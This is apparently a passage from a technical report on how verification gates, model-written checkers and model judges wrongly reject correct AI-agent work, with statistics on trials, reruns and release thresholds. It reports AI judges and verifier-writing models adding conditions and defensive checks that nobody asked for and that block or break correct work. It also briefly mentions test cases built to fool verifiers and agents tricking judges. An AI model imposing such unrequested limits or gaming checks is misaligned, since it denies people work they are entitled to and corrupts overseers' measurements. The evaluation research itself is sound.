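Consider the earlier example in which β is 18%, including 3 percentage points from a consistently wrong check. If a developer runs 100 correct outputs once each, the gate refuses about 18 of them, and nothing distinguishes one kind of refusal from the other. If the developer runs each output five times, the results look roughly like this:

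| Verdicts in five runs | Outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused every time | 3 | Consistently wrong check |
| Some refusals, some passes | 55 | Flaky check |
| Passed every time | 42 | No error observed |

The average refusal rate is still 18%, but the developer now knows that reruns could eliminate most of the refusals and that the gate has to change to accept three of the outputs.

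Five runs are enough to find common flakiness but not rare flakiness. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* calculates that one rerun is usually enough to show that a failure was flaky, but that it takes about 170 reruns to establish with 95% confidence that a test is not flaky. For tests whose results depend on the order they run in, the numbers are 3 and 209.

Few teams could do that for every change. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* suggests a few reruns for each change, more overnight, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. A team could run its known-correct set on the same schedule. Some practitioners in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* already do something similar on a small scale, running a new test several times before adding it to the main suite.

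Some of the runs should follow other work on the same machine without a clean-up in between. Otherwise the test will miss verdicts that depend on leftover state, such as the one from the event log in *Agent Mesh*.

### How many trials are enough

If a gate accepts about 300 correct outputs without a refusal, we can be 95% confident that β is below 1%, by the rule of three (3/300 = 1%). The exact formula gives 299. *Scoring What Matters* uses a more cautious two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and requires 368. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the purpose, and 99% confidence would require 459.

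The number required grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to a detector of AI-written text, where the known-correct set is human-written documents. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand of these would cause a false alert requires testing 2,995 of them and getting no false alerts.

A good gate can easily fail such a test. If β is 0.5%, the gate has a 22% chance of accepting 300 correct outputs in a row. A team could plan for 473 trials and allow one refusal, which supports the same 1% limit, but it has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it starts with 299 and adds more only after seeing a refusal, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Some methods let a team check the results at any time, but their bounds are much looser. In one analysis by Bhardwaj and colleagues,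 using such a method raised the upper bound on β from 7.4% to 21.4%.

The trials also have to be independent, so repeated runs on the same output don't count as separate trials. Testing 60 correct outputs five times each gives 300 verdicts, but a faulty check that refuses 3% of correct outputs has a 16% chance of refusing none of the 60. With 300 different outputs, that chance falls to about one in 10,000. To get both a tight bound on β and information about flakiness, a team therefore needs to test about 300 different outputs more than once each.

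Different outputs can also be too similar to count as independent trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that documents by the same author, or from related prompts, may break the assumption of independence. Ten harmless edits to each of 30 files produce 300 outputs, but if the gate's faults depend mostly on the original file, those outputs give little more information than 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the false rejection rate is close to 10%.

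### Auditing refusals in production

A prepared set contains only the kinds of work someone thought to include. Real use produces other kinds, but people rarely examine the outputs a gate refuses. The agent usually edits a refused output and submits it again, and the refused version is lost. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, a team needs to save each refused output with the gate's log and settings, draw a random sample, and have someone judge whether each sampled output met the requirement.

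The share of sampled refusals that were correct, s, is not β. To get β, the team also needs the number of refused outputs R, the number of passed outputs P and the share t of passed outputs that are correct:

β = Rs / (Rs + Pt)

In the first worked example, the gate refused 334 outputs and passed 666, of which 656 were correct. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the refusals and find that 43 were correct. The 95% interval for s is about 34% to 53%, which puts β between 15% and 21%. If the reviewers instead drew 100 outputs from all 1,000, they would find about 80 correct ones, including 14 that the gate had refused, and could only place β between 11% and 27%. Estimating t requires a separate sample of passed outputs, but it can be small if few defects pass the gate. Treating all 666 passed outputs as correct would change the estimate of β by only about 0.2 percentage points.

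Auditing refusals can be especially efficient when the gate is good. Suppose the gate refuses 200 of 1,000 outputs, and about 790 of the 800 it passes are correct. If reviewers examine 100 refusals and find none correct, at most about 3% of all refusals were wrong, or 6 of the 200. β is then at most about 0.75%, a tighter bound than testing the gate on 300 known-correct outputs would give.

However, reviewers' mistakes matter most in this situation. If a gate with β at 1% and α at 5% checks 800 correct and 200 defective outputs, it refuses 8 correct outputs and 190 defective ones. If reviewers mistake 5% of those defective outputs for correct work, a review of all the refusals would report about 17 false rejections instead of 8, and β would seem more than twice as high as it is. A second reviewer should therefore recheck some judgments, including some that agreed with the gate. It also helps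 to mix in some passed outputs and hide the verdicts, so that reviewers do not assume that everything they see is defective.

The sample should include at most one refusal from each task. An agent may submit nearly the same work many times, as in *Agent Mesh*, where the login probe refused such work six times. Counting all six refusals would make the sample look larger than it is and give too much weight to tasks where the agent got stuck.

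Reviewers should also be able to record that the agent's work never reached the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four of their tasks with four different coding agents. In the first trial, one agent failed every task after using all four attempts, while the other three passed every task on their first. The developers investigated the failures before publishing them and found that they had not given the agent permission to write files. The agent also used its own folder instead of the one the gate read. In a direct test, it created a file in its own folder and reported success. The gate correctly refused an unchanged folder, but its refusals were not evidence that the agent couldn't do the tasks. In the published trial, all 16 combinations of agent and task passed on the first attempt.

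## Verifiers written or run by language models

Writing a gate by hand for every task takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model write the checking program, which then runs like any other test. Others have a model read the finished work and give a verdict. A checking program usually repeats its mistakes, and someone can find them by reading the code, whereas a model acting as a judge has no such code to read and may change its verdict from one run to the next.

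### Checking programs written by models

*VerifierBench* covers 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. The program has to check which functions an agent called in 95 tasks, the agent's actions or their results (such as a changed shop order) in 80, and a code patch in 47. The model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, but not the reference solution or test cases.

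Of the 4,993 test cases, 1,566 are correct. These include one reference solution per task, 840 that differ from it only in presentation, and 504 that use another implementation or route. The incorrect cases are mostly ordinary errors, such as a missing step, but 798 are attempts to fool the verifier. The researchers labelled each case by how they had made it, before running any verifier. They then ran each benchmark's original verifier on the cases and settled disagreements by checking the task's requirements. As a result, they dropped 45 of the initial 267 tasks because the original verifiers or answer keys were faulty.

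Nineteen models wrote programs using the same agent software. Five of them scored as follows, averaged over tasks:

| Model | Correct cases accepted | Incorrect cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

All 19 models were worse at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work. Kimi K3 accepted the most correct cases, and GPT-6-astra had the best balance of the two rates. On average, the models accepted 79% of correct function calls, but only 40% of correct code and 28% of agents' correct actions and results.

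The programs sometimes crashed or ran out of time on correct cases and so gave no verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro's programs refused 325 of the 1,566 correct cases and gave no valid verdict on another 244. If a gate blocks everything without a valid verdict, β (the share of correct outputs refused) is 36%. Excluding the 244 cases lowers it to 25%.

### Tasks that no tested solution could pass

As mentioned earlier, most of the false rejections came from programs that refused every test case for their task (87.9% to 96.0% for each of the nine models with archived records). An average β is therefore misleading. In a separate batch, GPT-6-astra's programs refused 36.0% of correct cases on average, but few individual programs had a β anywhere near that:

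| Correct cases accepted | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 123 |
| Some | 23 |
| None | 76 |

The 76 tasks in the last row account for 34.2 of the 36.0 percentage points. For the 23 tasks in the middle row, β averaged about 17%.

If every correct solution had an independent 36% chance of refusal, an agent that submitted three different ones would have at least one accepted 95% of the time. But in this batch, it would pass most tasks easily and probably never pass the other 76, however many solutions it tried. There it would presumably keep repairing correct work until its budget ran out, as agents did on the *Agent Mesh* platform.

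Concentrated errors are at least easy to find. Running each program on one known-correct solution would have exposed all 76, and the remaining 146 programs would have had an average β below 3%. But it is hard to get a correct solution for a new task.

When a verifier accepts one correct solution, that is still weak evidence that it will accept others. A verifier that Qwen3.7 Plus wrote for a DNA-analysis task accepted the reference solution but rejected four of nine correct cases. In those four, the agent had left out an optional setting whose default value was the one the task needed.

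Checking that a verifier accepts the reference answer also doesn't measure α, the share of defective outputs it passes. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 checking programs that coding models wrote for office tasks at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs they tested failed the corrupted version, and 25 still gave it full marks.

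### Conditions that the task did not impose

To find out why programs refused correct work, the *VerifierBench* researchers read 16 programs by GPT-6-astra, covering 12 tasks. Each program imposed a condition that was not in the task's requirements:

| Unjustified condition | Programs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted only some valid formats | 5 | 35 |
| Refused actions that the customer was allowed to take | 3 | 27 |
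| Used an incomplete list of product words | 3 | 27 |
| Left a permitted query off a list of allowed tools | 2 | 18 |
| Protected source files that a fix could legitimately change | 3 | 12 |

One task involved an order with three office items: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. The program's list of office words did not include headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct cases.

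The researchers chose these programs because they had failed, so the table doesn't show how common each cause is. They also didn't remove the conditions to see whether the correct cases would then pass.

GPT-6-astra had tried to test its own programs. Eight of the 16 passed, but the tests used only solutions that the unjustified condition allowed. One program for Django, a web framework, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, and the model's test patch changed a different file. The other eight programs never accepted a correct solution during testing. The model acknowledged this in its final response each time but delivered the program anyway. A developer could at least refuse to install a verifier that has never accepted a correct solution.

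Higher reasoning effort did not solve the problem and raised the model's overall score by only half a point. The model could run each task's environment only 20 times, for exploration and testing combined. It hit that limit on 77 of 127 tasks with higher effort, up from 4.

A verifier can drop an unjustified condition without letting more defects through. Another program that GPT-6-astra wrote for the same Django task protected the tests but allowed changes to ordinary source files. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten incorrect ones.

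### Models that read the work and give a verdict

Models that judge work directly can err mostly in the other direction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, divided software and data tasks among three models. A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work, and a judge compared the result with the requirements. The judge could read the files and the executor's test logs but could not run anything. A deterministic script graded the work separately. In 1,083 runs with a verdict, the results were:

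| | Judge refused | Judge approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script passed the work | 20 | 285 | 305 |
| Script failed the work | 394 | 384 | 778 |

If we take the script as correct, the judges refused 6.6% of correct work (β) and approved 49.4% of defective work (α). Gemini 3 Flash made 16 of the 20 false rejections. It refused 18.6% of correct work and approved 77.0% of defective work, so a judge that refuses more correct work isn't necessarily better at catching defects.

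As with the retail verifier, the share of refused work that was correct depends on how much of the work was correct overall. It was 5% here, but would have been 34% if 80% of the work had been correct.

The 6.6% probably understates the harm from wrong objections, because it covers only final verdicts, and a judge can also send work back earlier in a run. In another part of the study, a judge asked the executor to add an overly defensive check to a promising patch, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it. Work broken this way would appear as defective in the final table. In a comparison on 155 tasks, removing the judge raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points.

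### Counting runs without a verdict

The table leaves out 942 of the experiment's 2,025 runs, which ended without a valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or a judge that had not finished. Kim and colleagues report that treating these as refusals lowers α from 49.4% to 22.3%. But that figure is 384 out of 1,720, which counts all 942 runs as defective work. Some may have contained correct work, and refusing those would be a false rejection.

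If x of the 942 contained correct work, then

α = 384 / (1,720 − x)  
β = (20 + x) / (305 + x)

Kim and colleagues do not give x, but their pass rates for all 27 combinations of models imply about 354 passing runs, 49 more than the 305 in the table. If they counted passes the same way in both places, x is about 49.

| Correct work among the 942 runs | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 6.6% |
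| 49 runs | 23.0% | 19.5% |
| Same share as in the other runs (265) | 26.4% | 50.0% |

Counting missing verdicts as refusals thus makes the judge look much better at stopping defects, while β could be anywhere from slightly worrying to very bad. The study's third figure, a 66.5% failure rate, counts every missing verdict as an error by the judge or the system. This is a reasonable measure of whether the whole setup works, but not of the quality of the judge's verdicts.

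### Different verdicts on the same work

Developers often try to make a model judge repeatable by fixing its version and setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used these settings to run four judges ten times on identical input, asking them to choose the better of two answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark.

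The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped its verdict about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on questions where it flipped at all. This implies that roughly one question in eight accounted for all the flips. Ayyagari suspects that the way cloud services batch requests affects the results, but did not test this.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a higher average flip rate, 13.6%, across 29 tasks. The rate exceeded 20% on over a quarter of the questions. At Scale AI, Shi and colleagues gave a production judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Whether such a spread changes a gate's verdict depends on the pass mark. These figures show that verdicts or scores changed, but they don't measure β, the rate at which a judge refuses correct work.

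A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for reliability, but the order of the answers biased both. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B agreed with the correct label only 64.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the 21 judges.

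The difference matters when deciding whether to rerun a judge. Let q be the probability that it refuses a particular correct output. Two runs on that output disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and β is the average of q over all correct outputs. Suppose one judge has q = 20% for every correct output, and another always refuses the same fifth of them, perhaps because of an unfamiliar format. Both have a β of 20%. Two runs of the first judge disagree 32% of the time, and taking the majority of three independent runs lowers its β to about 10%. Rerunning the second judge always gives the same result, so its β stays at 20%.

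A majority vote can make false rejection more likely for borderline work. If a single run has a 60% chance of refusing a correct output, the majority of three independent runs will refuse it about 65% of the time.

### Requiring both a deterministic check and a judge

Suppose a gate passes an output only if a deterministic check D and a model judge J both pass it. Compared with D alone:

- Every defective output that the combined gate passes must also have passed D. The combined gate therefore passes no additional defects, and α cannot rise.
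- Every correct output that D refuses is also refused by the combined gate, so β cannot fall.

The totals of correct and defective outputs are the same in both cases, which completes the proof. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the proof holds however accurate the judge is. An agent that tricks the judge into approving everything still has to pass D. If passing either D or the judge were enough, α could not fall and β could not rise.

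The proof compares verdicts on the same outputs, so it doesn't rule out that a judge could cause more defects by leading an agent to change working code, as in the *TeamBench* example.

For example, if a deterministic check with α = 20% and β = 2% receives 800 correct and 200 defective outputs, it refuses 16 correct ones and passes 40 defective ones. If a judge with the error rates from *TeamBench* then reviews the outputs that passed, and its errors are independent of the check's, it refuses 51 of the 784 correct outputs and catches 20 of the 40 defective ones. For the whole gate, β rises from 2% to 8.4% and α falls from 20% to 9.9%.

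The earlier rule for a looser gate also works in reverse: the added refusals are worth accepting if the correct outputs newly refused, times C_R, come to less than the defects newly caught, times C_A. The choice of judge makes a large difference:

| Judge's error rates | Correct outputs newly refused | Defects newly caught | Worth adding if a false acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26 | 25 | 1.0 false rejections |
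| All judges pooled | 51 | 20 | 2.5 false rejections |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 146 | 9 | 16 false rejections |

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of 98 correct runs in the study, so it would apparently catch 16 defects here without refusing any correct outputs. But 98 runs are too few to rule out a β of 3%, at which it would refuse about 24 correct outputs.

With the pooled rates, the limit rises from 2.5 to 12 if 95% of the outputs are correct, because there are fewer defects to catch. It rises to 25 if 80% are correct but the deterministic check already stops 98% of defects. A judge is therefore most useful when the agent is unreliable and the deterministic check is weak. A team with a good agent and a thorough test suite may lose more than it gains by adding a judge.

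Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a defect that the check misses may be hard for the judge to detect too. If the judge caught only 8 of the 40 defects, the limit would be 6.4 instead of 2.5. A team should therefore measure the judge's error rates on outputs that have already passed the deterministic check.

Letting the judge overrule the check would be much worse in this example. It would pass 15 of the 16 correct outputs that the check rejects, but it would also pass another 79 defective ones.

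The judge should not see the deterministic check's verdict either, because a judge that mostly copies the check will catch few of the defects it misses. Kim and colleagues had three models assess 285 runs, first with the script's verdict in view and then without it. Agreement among the models fell from 0.74 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash approved 15% of the runs when it could see the verdicts, about the same share as the script, but 53% when it could not.

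## Release gates that compare a noisy score with a threshold

The gates described so far judge one piece of work at a time. A team that changes an agent's prompt, model or tools has to judge the agent itself. The team usually runs the new version on a fixed set of examples, scores each result and blocks the release if the average score falls below a threshold. That average varies even between runs of an unchanged agent, because the agent takes different steps each time and a judge model can give identical work different scores.

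A version's true average is the value its average score would approach over a very large number of runs on the same set. A false rejection occurs when the gate blocks a version whose true average is at or above the threshold.

Consider a constructed example. A judge scores 400 fixed examples from 1 to 5. If the agent repeats any one example many times, its scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. The new version has a true average of 4.05, and the threshold is 4.0. The random errors on the 400 examples partly cancel, so the standard error of the average is

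1.0 / √400 = 0.05

A version with a true score of 4.05, measured with a standard error of 0.05, will score below the 4.0 threshold by chance about 16% of the time. Averaging four complete runs halves the standard error to 0.025 and cuts the chance of a false rejection to about 2%.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs, even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gate set at 60% would block an agent whose true solve rate is 61% about a quarter of the time.

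### Run-to-run variation and differences between examples

Some examples are harder than others, but that doesn't make this gate any noisier. Let mᵢ be the agent's true average on example i, and eᵢ its random error on that example in one run. The gate's score is then

average score = average of mᵢ + average of eᵢ

The set is fixed, so the average of mᵢ is the same in every run. Only the errors change.

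The standard error is easy to overestimate. Suppose the 400 values of mᵢ have a standard deviation of 1.5. The scores in a single run then have a standard deviation of about 1.8, because they combine both kinds of variation. A team that divides 1.8 by √400 gets a standard error of 0.09 instead of 0.05, and expects to block the acceptable version 29% of the time instead of 16%.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the two kinds prediction noise and data noise. If the team wants to know how the agent would do on other examples of the same kind, data noise matters and the right standard error is 0.09. A version can score safely above the threshold on these 400 examples and still disappoint users who bring different ones.

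To measure the run-to-run variation, a team can run the set several times, calculate the variance of each example's scores and average those variances. This gives a better estimate than comparing the runs' overall averages, because there are only a few of those. In a simulation by Wang with 100 examples and five runs, the estimate based on overall averages had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual examples.

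### Four remedies and their costs

The table applies four remedies, and one combination of them, to the constructed example. The unacceptable version has a true average of 3.95.

| Gate | Runs of the set | Acceptable version blocked | Unacceptable version passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Average of four runs | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One run, blocking only below 3.95 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
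| Four runs, blocking only below 3.975 | 4 | 0.1% | 16% |
| Comparison with a current version at 4.00 | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| Sequential test | Under 3 on average | Under 1% | Under 1% |

More runs reduce both kinds of error, but much less when a version's true score is close to the threshold. The gate would need 68 runs to block a version with a true score of 4.01 no more than 5% of the time. It would block a version with a true score of exactly 4.0 half the time, regardless of the number of runs.

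Repeating only the unstable examples can take fewer runs than repeating all of them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications. Suppose 80 of the 400 examples have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the other 320 have one of 0.5. The standard error of one run is still 0.05. Running the 80 unstable examples four times and the rest once lowers it to 0.032 and the false rejection rate to about 6%. This takes 640 example runs, compared with 1,600 for running all 400 examples four times. The team has to choose the unstable examples from earlier data. If it reran whichever examples had just scored badly, it would correct the unlucky scores and keep the lucky ones, so the average would come out too high.

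More runs can also make things worse if the judge is consistently wrong. Suppose it always scores 40 good answers one point too low. This lowers the average by 0.1, so a version that deserves 4.05 has an expected score of 3.95. One run would block it 84% of the time, and four runs 98%.

Allowing a margin below the threshold requires no extra runs, but it lets more unacceptable versions pass, because blocking only scores below 3.95 is the same as lowering the threshold to 3.95. That is reasonable if false rejections are a serious problem or if nobody had a strong reason for choosing 4.0. Combining a small margin with four runs keeps the original 16% chance of passing the unacceptable version and nearly eliminates false rejections of the acceptable one.

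### Comparison with the current version

A team may care less about reaching 4.0 than about not making the agent worse. It can then compare the new version with the one in use, but the current version's score also has error. With one run of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071

This is why the comparison does worse in the table than a fixed threshold, despite costing twice as much. A gate that blocks any version scoring lower than the current one will also block half of all equally good versions. Allowing a margin fixes this, but then each release can be slightly worse than the last. Ten releases that each lose 0.05 would lower the average by half a point, so the team should also keep a fixed minimum.

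Reusing the current version's old score saves a run, but that score is probably too high because the version had to pass the gate. Suppose its true average is 4.0 and the gate required a score of at least 4.0. Passing scores would then average 4.04, and an equally good successor, scored on one run, would fall below the old score three times out of four. The team should measure the current version again after release and use the new score whether it is higher or lower.

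Jarmak gives an example of how a single comparison can mislead. One configuration of an agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. A significance test on single runs does not show how much a repeat would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes this limitation in its main experiment and therefore repeats part of that experiment.

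Comparing the two versions example by example helps when a team wants to generalise beyond the test set, because it removes most of the variation in difficulty. Wang calculates that an ordinary comparison on HumanEval's 164 problems can distinguish two models scoring near 50% only if they differ by at least 11 points. Pairing the results and averaging repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. When he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two similar models during training, the remaining data noise was about a sixth of the run-to-run noise. Repeating runs may therefore be the most useful thing a team can do when testing small changes to an agent.

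### The sequential probability ratio test

A fixed number of runs wastes effort on versions that are clearly good or clearly bad. A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops when there is enough. The best-known method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It is easiest to follow for an agent that repeats one task and either passes or fails each time:

1. Choose an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, such as 90% and 80%.
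2. Choose the error rates. Here the gate may block an agent at 90% with probability β = 5% and pass an agent at 80% with probability α = 10%.
3. Start a total at zero. After each run, add the logarithm of how likely the result is at 80% divided by how likely it is at 90%. A pass adds log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and a failure adds log(0.2/0.1) = +0.693.
4. Pass the agent if the total falls to log(α/(1 − β)) = −2.25. Block it if the total rises to log((1 − α)/β) = +2.89. Otherwise, run the task again.

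Twenty passes in a row are enough to approve the agent, and each failure means it needs about six more passes. Five failures in a row at the start are enough to block it.

A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test averages about 54 runs if the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. It averages about 80 if the rate is near 85%, where the evidence is weakest, and some tests will take much longer. A practical gate therefore needs a maximum number of runs and a rule for reaching it.

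The same method works for the 400 examples. After each complete run, the gate adds the score minus 4.0 to a total. It passes the version if the total reaches 0.094 and blocks it if the total reaches −0.094. The limits are set for error rates of 2.3% at 4.05 and 3.95, the same as with four fixed runs, but the actual rates are lower because the total usually overshoots the limit. The gate shouldn't stop partway through the set, because the first 100 examples might be easier than the rest, and differences between examples would then matter again.

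### AgentAssay

In *AgentAssay* (March 2026), Bhardwaj describes a software package that applies these ideas to agents. Its basic test runs a task repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The third verdict, inconclusive, avoids blocking an agent on weak evidence, but it can be very common. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent passes 90% of its runs against a threshold of 85%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200. He recommends a maximum of 30 runs for typical CI use. At that maximum, with the interval test and the same threshold, an agent would have to succeed in all 30 runs to pass. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% would do that about 21% of the time, and nearly all its other verdicts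 would be inconclusive.

AgentAssay sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release, but it reports them to the CI system with a nonzero exit code. CI systems normally treat such a code as a failure, so the gate will block the release unless a team configures that code as a warning.

The experiments used 7,605 runs, five models and three kinds of task, and cost $227. The main comparison gave these results:

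| Method | Average runs per check | Claimed saving | Claimed detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | None | 0% |
| SPRT | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| SPRT with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The 78% saving comes from a best case in which every agent passed every run, so every sequential test ended in a pass after exactly 22 runs. For an agent at the 90% pass rate in the worked example, the expected saving is about 46%. Bhardwaj claims savings in that example of 52% for an acceptable agent and 69% for one that has become worse, but the paper's formulas give about 54 runs for both. Because no agent's pass rate fell, the experiment also couldn't show whether the shorter test catches a worse version as reliably as the longer one.

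Behavioural fingerprints summarise how an agent worked, including its tool use and the length of its output. A better prompt should also change behaviour, so detecting a change does not show that quality has declined. The account of the experiment mentions no deliberate change that the fingerprints could have detected. If nothing had changed, the 86% would be a rate of false alarms. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

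The 100% saving doesn't apply to a new version because, as Bhardwaj points out, it has no stored runs. The gate can reuse runs of the old version but needs fresh runs of the new one. The agents in the experiments also used far fewer tokens than many in real use. Depending on the model, they averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per run, a tiny fraction of what Google's FlowAgent used per repair attempt.

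AgentAssay is still a useful design, particularly because it doesn't force a verdict, but it hasn't settled how to test agents. Five months later, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concluded that a comprehensive framework for managing agents' nondeterminism "remains absent".

### When runs share an infrastructure fault

These calculations assume that the random errors are independent. An outage at a search tool or model provider breaks that assumption because it makes many examples go wrong together. In the constructed example, a fault that lowers seven answers from 4 to 1 reduces the average by 0.0525, so a version that would have averaged 4.05 falls below the threshold.

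Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two examples in the same run. The standard error of one run becomes

0.05 × √(1 + 399ρ)

A correlation of only 0.01 between results in the same run raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.05 to 0.11, and the false rejection rate from 16% to 33%. Averaging four runs lowers the false rejection rate to 19% if each run has its own faults, but only to 31% if the same fault affects all four.

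A sequential test can be especially vulnerable to a temporary fault because it may stop before the fault ends. If an outage causes the first five runs to fail, the SPRT described above blocks the agent immediately. It does so because the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and an agent with a 90% pass rate would then fail five runs in a row only once in 100,000 tests. With the same outage, a fixed test of 100 runs that blocks at 16 failures would still pass this agent more often than not.

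Bhardwaj acknowledges that AgentAssay assumes runs are independent, and suggests varying the random seeds, randomising the order of runs and keeping the test period short. A short test period protects against a provider updating the model halfway through, but also makes it more likely that a whole test falls within one outage.

Running the current version alongside the new one protects better, because a fault that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between their scores. With the same correlation of 0.01, a gate that compares four side-by-side runs of each version blocks an acceptable new version about 8% of the time, compared with 31% for four runs against a fixed threshold during one fault. Jarmak similarly recommends rerunning at least part of the old version's test and holding the release if the old version now fails too.

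A team can also use its records to check for faults that affect many examples at once. If errors are independent, the variation within individual examples predicts how much the overall average should vary. An average that varies by 0.11 when the predicted variation is 0.05 suggests such a fault.

### Repeating the gate until it passes

A team whose release has just failed by 0.01 will be tempted to run the gate again. This is the rule of accepting any passing run, applied to an average score. It is a very different procedure from planning several runs and averaging them all, even if the number of runs is the same. For the unacceptable version at 3.95, up to five runs give:

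| Rule | Unacceptable version passed |
|---|---|
| One run | 16% |
| Average of five planned runs | 1.3% |
| Release if any of five runs passes | 58% |

The planned average uses all five scores, so low ones count against the version. The other rule discards each failing score and allows another attempt. With no limit on attempts, every version eventually passes, and this one would need about six attempts on average.

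Keeping all the scores helps, but it isn't enough if the team can choose when to stop. If the team recalculates the average after each run and releases the version as soon as the average reaches 4.0, the version at 3.95 would pass about 20% of the time. Sequential tests also check after every run, but they use limits set in advance to allow for the repeated checks, and they can end in a rejection as well as a pass.

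Developers can rerun a gate without meaning to. If they reword the prompt after a narrow failure and resubmit it, the gate treats it as a new version. If the rewording makes no real difference, they have only run the gate again and discarded the old score. Jarmak recommends recording the release rule before the first comparison. For this gate, the rule should include the number of runs and what happens after a narrow failure. For example, a team could plan three more runs for any score within 0.05 of the threshold and average all four scores, as long as it does this for narrow passes as well as failures.

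## Coding test suites that reject correct solutions in benchmarks and training

Averaging more runs reduces the random error in a score, but it can't correct for a test that refuses the same correct solution every time. In a coding benchmark, the tests decide which solutions earn credit. If an agent really solves a share c of the problems, its expected score is

score = c(1 − β) + (1 − c)α

If a benchmark's tests reject 15% of correct solutions (β) and accept 5% of incorrect ones (α), an agent that solves 80% of the problems would score 69%, and leaderboard readers would attribute the missing 11 points to a lack of ability. Developers also use such tests to train models. A model then gets no reward for correct solutions that the tests reject, and may learn to stop producing them.

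### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes the tests for each problem from the project developers' fix and hides them from the agent. The developers wrote the tests to check that one fix, so they can depend on details that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many remained.

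The new audit covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the task does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
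| Tests check features that the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher, since o3's success on the other 362 shows only that the tests accept o3's solutions. Neither percentage is β, because nobody counted how many correct solutions the tests refused. OpenAI says all 82 have tests that reject correct solutions, but it doesn't explain the seven in the last row.

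One of the problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report asks for diagrams to show type hints. The developer who fixed it happened to write a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original fix resolved three bug reports, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

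A model can still pass such tests if the original fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it. False rejections therefore lower scores more for models that work from the description than for models that can reproduce the fix from training.

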